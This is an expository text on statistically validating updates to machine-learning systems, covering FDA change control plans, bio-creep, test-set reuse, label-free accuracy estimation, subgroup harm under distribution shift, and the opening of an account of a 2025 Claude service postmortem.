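In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe changes in advance and then make them without a new application each time. American law now allows the agency to authorise a plan for such changes, called a *predetermined change control plan*, together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks.

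The changes must be specific and verifiable and must keep the device within its intended use. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the manufacturer should also state how often updates may occur, whether they are automatic, and whether every hospital gets the same version.

The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), describes the performance evidence in detail. The manufacturer should keep the test data away from the model's developers and compare each modified version with both the original device and the last modified version. For every planned change, the manufacturer should set the performance measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests beforehand. It should also check that a gain in sensitivity does not come with an unacceptable loss of specificity. The FDA reviews the tests and margins the manufacturer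 proposes but does not prescribe particular ones.

If a version fails, the manufacturer should record the failure and leave the change out. The manufacturer may test again only if an investigation finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Retesting is reasonable after a corrupted data file, but interpreting this exception broadly would give a bad version a second chance to pass by luck.

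Other regulators are adopting the same idea. The insurer Medmarc reported in September 2026 that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum had published final guidance on predetermined change control plans for all medical software (*IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*). The FDA has not settled how to regulate devices built on generative models, and is taking comments on a discussion paper until 19 October 2026. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own.

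### How permitted losses add up

Suppose ContaCT's maker had a plan that accepted any update whose sensitivity was shown to be less than 2 percentage points below that of the previous version. Five updates could then lower sensitivity by almost 10 points, from 87% to just over 77%. Out of 100 patients with a blocked artery, the software would miss nearly 23 instead of 13, although every update had passed its non-inferiority test. Feng and colleagues call this gradual decline *bio-creep*, a term from drug trials, where it describes the same decline across a series of new drugs that are each compared with the last one accepted.

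Losses can build up over repeated updates even without bad luck in testing. An update that is truly 1 point worse is within a 2-point margin, so the test is right to pass it. If the standard error is 0.4 points, the update passes 80% of the time, and with more data it passes almost always. Larger samples therefore protect against updates that exceed the margin but make a long series of smaller losses more likely to pass.

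Feng and colleagues use a stricter rule than plain non-inferiority. A new version may not fall below the reference by more than the margin on any measure, and it must be better on at least one. Performance can still decline under this rule. A maker can give up 2.5 points of sensitivity to gain 1.25 points of specificity, then do the reverse in the next update. Each update improves one measure, but after both, sensitivity and specificity are each 1.25 points lower.

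They simulated this pattern under several approval policies, with a margin of 5 points on both measures and 50 runs per simulation. In the first simulation, the proposed versions got steadily worse over 200 rounds. The first round brought 200 new patients, and each later round brought ten more than the one before. In the second, which lasted 100 rounds, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then switched between declining and improving every ten rounds. In the third, the developer refitted a simple model to a growing set of patients for 40 rounds, so most updates were real improvements.

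The table gives the sensitivity of the version in use. The first two columns of results show it at the end of the simulation, and the last shows the average over all rounds.

| A new version must pass against | Steady decline, end | Rise and fall, end | Growing data, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Nothing (all updates allowed) | not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% |
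| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| All approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| The same, but improvements add to the budget | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

When proposals got steadily worse, the policy of comparing each one with the last approved version lost 7.3 points of sensitivity and 6.8 points of specificity. The other tested policies lost about 1 point. But Feng and colleagues designed this simulation to provoke errors, so it shows that bio-creep can happen but not how often. In the second simulation, where good and bad proposals alternated, the same policy did as well as any.

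### Which version to compare with

One remedy is to compare every update with the original. Requiring each version to be less than 2 points below the original keeps the total loss below 2 points, however many updates there are. But poor updates can pass easily once the software has improved well beyond the original, as it did in the rise-and-fall simulation. There, this policy approved about 43 versions and finished 5 points below the policies that compared each update with all approved versions.

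The FDA's recommendation to compare each update with both the original and the last version is better than using either alone, but it can still miss a gradual decline from an improved version. Suppose an update raises ContaCT's sensitivity from 87% to 93%, and the next five each lower it by 1.5 points. Each of the five is within 2 points of its predecessor, and the last, at 85.5%, is also within 2 points of the original. Yet sensitivity is now 7.5 points below that of the best version. Comparing each update with all approved versions would have stopped the decline at 91.5%, because the next step, to 90%, is 3 points below the best. A manufacturer can prevent this by adding the best approved version to the plan as a third reference.

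A software maker can easily keep old versions for comparison and run them on new patients' images. This becomes difficult when an update changes the input. If the new version needs images from a different scanner, the old versions may not work on those images, and the maker would then have to scan some patients twice.

The law also fixes which version of a device competitors' products are compared with. Manufacturers bring many devices to the American market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. If the predicate has a change plan, FDA guidance requires manufacturers to compare their device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. This prevents an unreviewed decline in the predicate's performance from lowering the standard for other companies. A modified version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared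 it in a new submission.

Another remedy is to shrink the margin so that the permitted losses add up to no more than a fixed total. For five updates and a total of 2 points, each update could have a margin of 0.4 points. This method doesn't require old versions, but it requires far more patients. By the sample-size formula for compressed models, a non-inferiority test with a 10% disagreement rate needs about 1,550 patients for a 2-point margin and about 38,600 for a 0.4-point margin. Halving the margin at every update (1 point, 0.5, 0.25 and so on) would allow any number of updates, but the fifth would need about 1.6 million patients. A shrinking margin is therefore impractical for most medical software.

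### A budget of error

A separate problem is that an unacceptable update can pass its test by chance. As calculated earlier, if twenty updates at the limit of the margin are tested independently, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. To keep that chance below 5%, the maker could run each test at the 0.25% level, which requires a little over twice as many patients per test.

This works only if the maker knows how many updates there will be. Feng and colleagues instead limit the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. If $\alpha_t$ is the error level of the test started in round $t$, and $\alpha$ is the whole budget, the levels of the tests that count towards the current window must satisfy

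$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{window}}\alpha_t\le\alpha.$$

Each new test uses part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back when the test leaves the window. The simulations used a budget of 0.2 and a window of 15 rounds. Dividing the budget evenly gives each test a significance level of about 1.3%, which requires about 50% more patients than a level of 5%. An unlimited window would give the strongest protection, but the budget would run out and approvals would eventually stop.

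Comparing an update with all approved versions uses no more of the budget than comparing it with one. The policy runs the comparisons in a fixed order, starting with the oldest version, and stops at the first failure. A bad update can pass them all only if it wrongly passes against the first version in that order to which it is not an acceptable successor, and the chance of that is at most $\alpha_t$.

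The last policy in the table lets a maker earn more budget by showing that a version is better than the previous *benchmark*, the last version to have shown such an improvement. It limits the ratio of bad approvals to benchmarks. Feng and colleagues counted benchmarks instead of approvals because a maker could easily inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other. In the simulations, this policy hardly differed from the simpler one.

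A budget limits mistakes but not the losses that the margin permits. If a maker compared each update only with the last version, even a perfect test would allow bio-creep. The policies with budgets avoided it because they also compared updates with every approved version.

Both policies assume that the relative quality of two versions stays fairly constant. Feng and colleagues tested them in a simulation that broke this assumption by making each version's performance rise and fall in waves. The proposed version was worse on average but sometimes better. The policy with a budget finished at 63.3% sensitivity, compared with 77.3% for keeping the original. The size of that gap depends on where in the wave the simulation stopped, but the policy's average sensitivity over the whole run was also lower, at 68.7% compared with 71.2%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms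 in non-stationary settings* (2020) therefore treats distribution shift as a problem that needs different approval policies.

### Using one test set many times

The discussion so far has assumed that each update is tested on different patients. When updates share a single test set, some will look better only because they happen to suit its cases. If a developer uses 500 test cases to compare the current version with twenty variants that are all exactly as good, and the disagreement rate is 10%, the standard error of each comparison is 1.4 percentage points. If the chance errors are independent, the best of the twenty will appear about 2.6 percentage points better than the current version on average. A developer who starts the next round from that variant and uses the same cases to pick again will overstate the improvement further.

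The damage depends on how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose the developer never sees the test cases and learns only the results. If there are $N$ versions that could end up being tested, depending on how earlier results came out, then with 95% confidence no tested version's measured accuracy on $n$ cases exceeds its true accuracy by more than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(N/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

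The table applies this bound to 1,000 test cases.

| What the developer does | Possible versions, $N$ | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one version | 1 | 3.9 points |
| Tests twenty versions chosen in advance | 20 | 5.5 points |
| Chooses each of twenty after pass-or-fail results, with at most three passes | 6,195 | 7.7 points |
| Chooses each of twenty after any pass-or-fail results | about 1 million | 9.2 points |
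| Chooses each of twenty after seeing exact scores | about 10⁵⁷ | 26 points |

These are worst-case limits, and real developers would usually do much less damage. But these limits show why a manufacturer should report only a pass or a fail to its developers. In its guidance, the FDA allows manufacturers to reuse test data and asks how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

Two methods from 2015 reduce how much each answer reveals about the test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed the *reusable holdout*, in which developers can query the test set only through a program. The program calculates a version's accuracy on both the training data and the test data. If the two figures are close, it reports the training figure, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the test figure with random noise added, which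 makes the answer less precise. Each of these noisy answers uses up part of a fixed budget, and when the budget is gone, the manufacturer needs a new test set. Developers can therefore ask very many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting.

Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit many models to a public ranking. It reports a new score only if a submission beats the best so far by at least a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With steps of 5 percentage points, the reported accuracy can rise at most twenty times, however many models people submit, so developers can react to far fewer possible sequences of scores. However, extra data reduces the error in the best score more slowly than it would in a single ordinary test. The error shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about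 eight times as many cases instead of four.

Both methods assume that all the cases come from one unchanging population. Feng and colleagues add that neither can evaluate an update that uses a new kind of input, such as a blood test, because the old records don't contain it. The Ladder also suits a ranking better than a medical approval, because a non-inferiority test needs an accurate score for a version slightly worse than the best, which the Ladder doesn't give.

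Later evidence suggests that reusing test data often does less harm than it could in theory. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, comparing scores on test data that entrants could query repeatedly with scores on data held back until the end. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for a collection of photographs that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but models that had scored higher on the old test still tended to score higher on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to slightly harder images.

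That is reassuring for large public benchmarks, but less so for a medical device. The old photograph test had 50,000 images, while a hospital study may contain a few hundred patients with the disease, so chance differences between versions are much larger. A preserved ranking also does not show that a new version is within 2 points of an old one.

### Fresh patients or faster updates

It is safest to test each update on patients whose records arrived after the developers finished it. The developers can't have fitted the software to those patients, and the results describe the people now using the service. The policies proposed by Feng and colleagues rely on such data for their error guarantees.

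But somebody has to establish the correct answer for each patient. In the example above, a test of ContaCT's sensitivity with a 2-point margin needed about 1,550 patients with a blockage. If one scan in ten shows a blockage, specialists would have to read about 15,500 scans for every update. Some diagnoses also take a long time. Feng and colleagues describe a cancer blood test that the company GRAIL was then studying, for which the correct answer was whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. Once such a test is in use, its results influence which patients doctors examine, so doctors may never learn the correct answer for some patients.

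Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, likewise say that correct labels are often late, expensive or missing after release. They cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for monitoring after release. They want researchers to develop tests that need fewer labels, for example by substituting billing codes or early outcomes, but warn that these substitutes can be noisy and may become less reliable over time.

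Waiting for labels also harms patients when the update is good. Suppose the hospitals using ContaCT see 1,000 blockages a year. Delaying an update that adds 4 points of sensitivity by six months would mean 20 more missed blockages, the same number as using an update that is 2 points worse for a year. In the growing-data simulation, where most updates were improvements, average sensitivity was 92.2% when every update went straight into use and 84.0% when each had to pass a test against the last version. The error budget and the extra comparisons lowered sensitivity by only another 1.5 points. The simulation's setup makes fast updating more valuable, because the developer started with just 20 patients and had much to gain from more data. The maker of a mature product has less reason to hurry, because it has less to gain from each update and more to lose from a bad one.

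The maker can use different approaches for different updates. It could test routine retraining on a partly renewed set of cases, telling developers only whether the update passed, and save a test set of entirely new patients for major changes. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy approving updates in between. That review would also be a good time to retire the old test set.

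## An image classifier used in new places and on new groups

Testing every medical update on new patients is slow because specialists must establish the right answer for each patient. A company that wants to use an image classifier in a new country may have thousands of new images and no right answers for any of them. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-inferiority test for this situation. The test estimates the classifier's accuracy on the company's unlabelled images and on the original test images, and approves the classifier if the data show that any drop is smaller than a set margin.

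The filter evaluates a single classifier in two places, while a replacement involves two classifiers. Replacing a component is difficult for the same reason, though, because the evidence that the new one is as good as the old one usually comes from a different mix of inputs than it will receive in use.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

An image classifier gives every category a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. When the classifier is wrong, the top category often stands out less. The filter summarises the scores in twelve signals, including the highest probability, the gap between the two highest scores, and the entropy, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the categories.

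The provider sets aside some labelled images that were not used to train or test the classifier, and fits a logistic regression to them. This simple statistical model turns the signals for an image $x$ into an estimated probability $p_c(x)$ that the classifier's answer is right. The average of $p_c(x)$ over a set of images is the estimated accuracy on that set, and calculating it requires no labels for those images.

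The null hypothesis is that accuracy on the user's images is lower by more than the margin $m$. With $\bar p$ for the average estimate, $s^2$ for the variance of the estimates and $n$ for the number of images, the test statistic is

$$t=\frac{\bar p_{\text{user}}-\bar p_{\text{test}}+m}{\sqrt{s_{\text{user}}^2/n_{\text{user}}+s_{\text{test}}^2/n_{\text{test}}}}.$$

In large samples, the filter returns "suitable" if $t$ is above 1.645. Otherwise it returns "inconclusive", because the classifier may be worse or there may be too few images to tell. Suppose the estimated accuracy is 62% on 2,500 test images and 61% on 2,500 user images, and the estimates for individual images have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the difference is then 0.85 points. With a margin of 3 points, $t$ is 2.4 and the result is "suitable", but with a margin of 2 points, $t$ is 1.2 and the result is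 "inconclusive".

### Satellite images, cells and comments

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three public datasets. The first contains satellite images of 62 kinds of building and land use. They trained a classifier on older images and tested it on groups from different years and regions. Its accuracy was 63% on images from 2010, 49% on images from 2017, and 34% on images of Africa from 2016 and 2017. The second dataset contains microscope images of human cells, grouped by cell type and batch of experiments. The third contains online comments that a language model labels as toxic or not, grouped by the identities they mention. The model's accuracy was 92% for comments mentioning Christians and 78% for comments mentioning Black people.

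All the main experiments used a margin of zero, so a classifier counted as suitable only if it did at least as well on the user's data as on the test data.

| Data | Decisions that were right | Unsuitable cases approved |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, same period as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| Satellite images, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Cells, same experiments as training | 100% | 0% |
| Cells, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |
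| Comments | 93.3% | 0.2% |

The figure of 91.9% is less impressive than it looks, because a filter that never approved anything would have been right almost three-quarters of the time. Unsuitable cases were nearly three times as common as suitable ones in that row. The rate of false approvals is better evidence. The filter approved none of the about 8,400 satellite experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, and it approved at least 80% of the time when accuracy had risen by more than 3 points. However, these experiments overlap heavily, since nearly 29,000 of them reuse 46 groups of images and three copies of one classifier, and the same image can belong to both a year group and a region group.

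The choice of signal can matter a lot. On later satellite images, the filter did as well with the highest raw score alone as with all twelve signals. With only the spread of the raw scores, it approved 81% of the unsuitable cases.

A margin of zero is also an easy test of the method, because the filter only has to get the direction of the change right. Pouget and colleagues found that the filter often overestimates accuracy on new images, and that the overestimate grows as accuracy falls, but by less than the fall itself. For example, if the filter detects only 60% of any loss, it estimates a real loss of 8 points as 4.8 points. That estimate fails at a margin of zero, but would pass at a margin of 5 points in a large enough sample. For this reason, false approvals became more common when Pouget and colleagues tried a 5-point margin on later satellite images.

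### When the estimates stop being right

The filter's error guarantee depends on *calibration*, meaning that of all the images with an estimated 80% chance of a right answer, 80% do have one. A known average error is tolerable because the provider can correct the margin for it. If $\Delta$ is the estimated accuracy minus the real accuracy, the corrected margin is

$$m'=m+\Delta_{\text{test}}-\Delta_{\text{user}}.$$

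If an estimate is 3 points too high on the user's images but correct on the test images, a margin of 5 points falls to 2. There is no guarantee if the errors are unknown.

Calibration fails without warning under outcome shift. Suppose a planning authority starts to count solar farms as industrial sites instead of farmland. The images have not changed, so the classifier's scores and the filter's estimate stay the same while real accuracy falls. No method that uses only unlabelled images can detect this, and Pouget and colleagues claim to detect only the effects of covariate shift. Even under covariate shift, new images may be unlike any the provider used to fit the regression. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) warns that well-calibrated estimates may collapse when the data change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which also tries to estimate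 the accuracy of image classifiers without labels, is limited to covariate shift as well.

The prospects are better if the user's data, such as comments about one religion, are part of the population the provider already sampled. The provider can then use *multicalibration*, which adjusts the estimates until they are right on average within each of many groups.

Otherwise someone has to label some of the user's images. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the provider periodically collect a small labelled sample to measure $\Delta_{\text{user}}$, although they didn't correct for it in their experiments. Correcting for it would turn the filter into a prediction-powered method of the kind mentioned earlier. But the sample can't be very small. If the error on a single image has a standard deviation of 0.4, then 100 labels give a standard error of 4 points, and reducing that to 1 point takes 1,600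 labels. A test that treated the measured error as exact would approve too easily.

A pass also does not show that the new classifier is as good as the one it replaces. The old classifier may have gained accuracy on the user's images while the new one's accuracy stayed the same. To judge a replacement, the operator needs to know how the difference in accuracy between the two changes with the inputs.

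### How far a result can travel

Two equivalent classifiers can stop being equivalent when the mix of inputs changes, as happened in the sorting office. Suppose a new classifier is 0.3 points more accurate than the old one on images from Europe and 2.7 points less accurate on images from Africa. In the test data, 90% of the images are from Europe and 10% are from Africa, so the average difference is 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 2.7 = 0. If those shares are reversed in use, the average difference is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 2.7 = −2.4 points, which is outside a 2-point margin.

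An operator who can't predict the new mix may still be able to limit how unusual it is. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in the test data and $q(x)$ its probability in use. Their ratio $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ is the *density ratio*, and it says how much more often the input occurs in use. With $d(x)$ again for the expected difference between the components on input $x$, the average difference in use is

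$$\Delta_{\text{use}}=\sum_x q(x)\,d(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,d(x).$$

If no input is more than $B$ times as common in use as in the test, $w(x)$ is at most $B$. Replacing $d(x)$ with its absolute value can only make the sum larger, so

$$|\Delta_{\text{use}}|\le B\sum_x p(x)\,|d(x)|.$$

The difference in use is therefore at most $B$ times the average absolute difference on the test. The bound is tighter for non-inferiority because inputs on which the new component is better cannot cause a loss, so they count as zero. In the example, $B$ is 9 and the average loss counted this way is 0.1 × 2.7 = 0.27 points, so the loss in use is at most 2.43 points, compared with an actual loss of 2.4.

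The bound allows a much larger loss when many individual answers change. Between the two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B described earlier, 9.12% of the answers turned from right to wrong, although the accuracies differed by only 0.58 points. If the input determines which answers flip, then with $B=2$ the questions whose answers turned wrong could be twice as common in use, and those whose answers turned right could be absent. Accuracy would then fall by 2 × 9.12 = 18.2 points.

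Flips caused by sampling noise do not carry this risk. Suppose that on 36.5% of the questions, each version is right half the time, independently and at random, and that the two versions always agree on the rest. One run of each version would show about 9.1% of the answers turning from right to wrong. But $d(x)$ is zero for every question, so no change in the mix of questions could cause a loss.

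An evaluator can tell the two cases apart only by running each version several times on each item. Even then, averaging the apparent losses overstates the loss, because some items look worse by luck. The evaluator can also use half the runs to pick the items that look worse and the other half to measure the loss on them. This second estimate errs low, so on average the true value lies between the two. A fixed image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, so its flips depend on the input. If the operator retrains it regularly, they may also depend on the training seed.

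The operator still has to justify the value chosen for $B$. In the satellite data, the share of images that came from Africa rose from 4.0% in 2013 to 2015 to 11.7% in the next two years, a factor of 2.9, so an operator who had assumed $B=2$ would have been wrong within a few years. If the new inputs include some that could never have appeared in the test, such as images from a new type of camera, $B$ is infinite and the bound is useless.

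### Reweighting the old results

When the operator does know the new mix, or has unlabelled inputs from it, *importance weighting* gives an estimate instead of a bound. If $D_i$ is the measured difference on test item $i$ and $w_i$ its density ratio, the estimated difference in use is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{use}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iD_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

For named groups, each group's weight is its share of the data in use divided by its share of the test data. For images, the analyst can train a second classifier to distinguish test images from images in use. If the two sets are equally large and this classifier gives an image a 75% chance of coming from use, the image's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that analysts can avoid modelling every feature by calculating weights for a few slices of the data that matter to performance.

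Weighting makes the results less precise because a few items count for most of the total. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Suppose the test has 900 European and 100 African images, but the shares expected in use are 10% and 90%. The weights are then 1/9 and 9, and the effective sample size is 123. At a disagreement rate of 10% in both groups, the standard error rises from 1.0 to 2.9 points, which is far too large for a 2-point margin. The effective size can't fall below $n/B$, here 111, so an operator can work out the worst possible loss of precision in advance. When labels are affordable, collecting new test images in the proportions expected in use is more efficient.

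Reweighting cannot correct for outcome shift, as the sorting-office example showed. It also does not help when past decisions determined which labels exist. For example, a hospital may know a test result only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) combines corrections for this problem and for covariate shift, assuming that the recorded features explain which labels are missing. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the true loss than those from methods that corrected for only one of these problems.

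### A claim for every group

An operator who expects the mix to keep changing may want to show that the new component is no worse in any group. The evaluator runs a non-inferiority test in each group at the 5% level and approves the component only if it passes every test. As with the two halves of TOST, this needs no correction for the number of tests, because a component that is too much worse in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. A search for harmed groups needs a correction, because testing ten independent groups for a loss at the 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

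Requiring every test to pass makes it hard for a good component to succeed. If ten independent groups each have enough data for an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time. For an 80% chance overall, each group needs a 98% chance of passing, which takes about 2.2 times as many items. With a disagreement rate of 10% and a 2-point margin, that is about 3,350 items per group, or 33,500 in total. Testing only the average would take about 1,550 items, the number calculated for medical software.

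A replacement may fail the test because a group has too few images. The later satellite data contain 5,858 images of Europe and 666 of Oceania. At a 10% disagreement rate, the lower confidence limit for Oceania would be 2.02 points below the estimated difference in accuracy, so a replacement with the same measured accuracy as the original would fail at a 2-point margin.

*Pooling* uses results from all groups to estimate each one, so each group needs less data. The analyst assumes that the groups' true differences cluster around a common average and moves each group's estimate towards it, moving the noisiest estimates most. Suppose the common average is zero, true differences vary between groups with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one small group has an estimate of −2.7 with a standard error of 3. Pooling changes the estimate to −0.27, with a 90% interval from −1.8 to +1.3. The group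 now passes at a 2-point margin, although its own data are compatible with a loss of more than 7 points.

Pooling is reasonable if the group is typical of the collection. But it poorly protects a group that is unlike the others, because it treats that group's unusual result mostly as noise. The error rate holds on average over groups of the assumed kind, not for each group. When the claim is about every group, pooled estimates can help plan where to collect more data, but approval should rest on each group's own results.

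### The worst group of a given size

Both approaches require a list of groups, and harm may fall on a combination nobody listed, such as older patients of one ethnicity. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) avoids the list by looking for the group with the highest average loss among those that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the test population. The evaluator chooses the attributes $Z$ that may define this group, such as age, region or year. If $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss for people or images with those attributes, the worst-case loss is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the share $\alpha$ where it is highest.

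This is the density-ratio bound in another form. A group that makes up half of the test data becomes twice as common when it makes up all of the data in use, so a minimum share $\alpha$ corresponds to $B=1/\alpha$. The possible loss depends on which attributes define the groups. With $B=2$, a shift toward the individual questions that flipped could produce a loss of 18.2 points, but a shift between regions or years produces no extra loss if flips are spread evenly over every region and year.

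Because $\mu(Z)$ cannot be observed directly, the method uses one part of the data to predict the loss from the attributes, and another part to measure the loss among the cases with the highest predicted loss. The parts then swap roles, and the method averages the results. If the predictions are poor, the chosen group will not be the worst one, and the estimate will tend to be too low. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) proposes a similar estimator, but Li and colleagues argue that its proof contains an error and that the estimator does not remove the bias as claimed. Neither method can find a group absent from the test data.

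Li and colleagues compared four classifiers on the satellite images. One used CLIP, which was first trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and the other three started from models trained on a smaller collection of photographs. The loss in the table is cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

| Classifier | Accuracy, older images | Loss, older images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images of Africa |
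|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% |

The average loss on older images favoured DenseNet IRM, which had the lowest overall accuracy on later images. The worst-case loss, calculated from the same older images, favoured CLIP, which did best on later images both overall and in Africa. The test used one dataset and four candidates, and the researchers included CLIP because others had already found it robust. CLIP classified only 38% of the African images correctly, so the method picked the best candidate but did not show that it was good enough.

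Comparing the worst-case losses of the old and new components can mislead, because the two may do worst on different groups. The evaluator should instead look for the group where the new component's loss exceeds the old one's by the most. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) developed this method for treatment effects, and swapping a component can count as a treatment. An evaluator who runs both classifiers on every image has an advantage over a medical trial, which observes each patient either with the treatment or without it.

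In the example with European and African images, the worst tenth of the test population loses 2.7 points and the worst half loses 0.3. The loss stays within 2 points for every group that makes up at least 13% of the test population. Reporting this threshold lets users decide whether their own inputs could differ from the test population by more than the 13% threshold covers.

Jeong and Namkoong show that a positive average effect can quickly disappear when the population changes. In American survey data from 2009 with 82,993 observations, people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, were more likely to have seen a doctor recently, after adjustment for other differences. The effect was significant on average, but not among the 80% of the population for whom it was weakest. As the population changed over the next decade, the average effect stopped being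 significant too. By contrast, in an experiment with 20,783 people, calling public support "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" made people more likely to say that the government spent too much on it, and this effect held for every group that made up at least a fifth of the sample.

Their sample-size formula is $n=6.2\,\sigma_\alpha^2/\epsilon^2$ for an 80% chance of detecting a worst-case effect of size $\epsilon$. If the noise is similar everywhere, the variance $\sigma_\alpha^2$ grows at least in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the subgroup's share of the population. Checking every subgroup that makes up a fifth of the population therefore takes at least five times as much data as testing the average.

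### Finding who was harmed and why

Once a model is in use and some correct answers have arrived, an operator can look for groups that have actually suffered. Harvineet Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether any sizeable group lost accuracy and whether covariate shift or outcome shift caused the loss. Let $Z_0(x)$ be the expected loss on input $x$ in the original setting and $Z_1(x)$ the expected loss in the new one. For a group $A$, the change in average loss splits into two parts:

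$$\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_1[Z_0\mid A]-\operatorname{E}_0[Z_0\mid A]}_{\text{covariate shift}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0\mid A]}_{\text{outcome shift}}.$$

The subscript on $\operatorname{E}$ shows which setting the inputs come from. The first part changes the mix of inputs while keeping the old relation between inputs and outcomes, and the second changes that relation while keeping the new inputs.

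The operator chooses a minimum group size and a tolerated loss. For each kind of shift, the null hypothesis is that no group of at least that size lost more than the tolerance. The method fits models to half of the data to find the group of people likely to have lost the most, then tests that group on the other half. Because the test uses new data and a single group, it avoids the false alarms that come from testing many groups at once.

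The burden of proof here is the reverse of the Suitability Filter's, so a failure to reject does not show that every group is safe. In a simulation with 8,000 cases from each setting, the method detected a harmful outcome shift in one group just 56% of the time, compared with 94% for a covariate shift.

If the test finds harm, a second stage checks whether a change in only a few variables could explain it. The null hypothesis is that a given set of variables explains the harm, and the method flags every set for which it cannot reject that hypothesis. With little data, it will also flag poor explanations, so Singh and colleagues leave an expert to confirm the cause.

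They applied the method to a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained on census data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average and by 19.4 points in a group that made up half of the Louisiana data. Demographic variables could explain the losses from both kinds of shift. The researchers then compared retraining the model for everyone with updating it only for the affected group and variables. Retraining raised the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with public insurance above a randomly chosen person without it, from 69.2% to 73.0%. The targeted update raised it to 74.8%, although the confidence intervals for the two updates overlap.

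Retraining also made predictions much worse for one group, whose AUC was 41.8% after retraining, compared with 66.4% after the targeted update. Both figures are uncertain (the intervals are 25 to 59% and 47 to 84%), but they illustrate how a replacement that improves average performance can harm a group that the old version worked adequately for.

Their other case was a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly. When they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients, accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 15.4 in a group that covered 42% of the new patients. The method flagged the same variable, the number of emergency visits, under both kinds of shift. On checking, the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the extraction, the test no longer found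 significant harm from covariate shift. Retraining the model would have fitted it to a data error. (The discussion of faults in the Claude service covers how to separate the effect of a component from changes around it.)

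## Faults in the Claude service and how to find their cause

A data error made the hospital model look worse than it was. The operator of a live service has a similar problem when results get worse after an update, because the update may be at fault or users may have started sending harder requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published reports on two such episodes. Each had several overlapping causes, which the company found only after weeks of user complaints.

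### Three infrastructure faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the earlier episode. The company runs Claude on three kinds of chip and aims for the same quality on all of them. On 5 August, its software began mistakenly sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share began to climb. It reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

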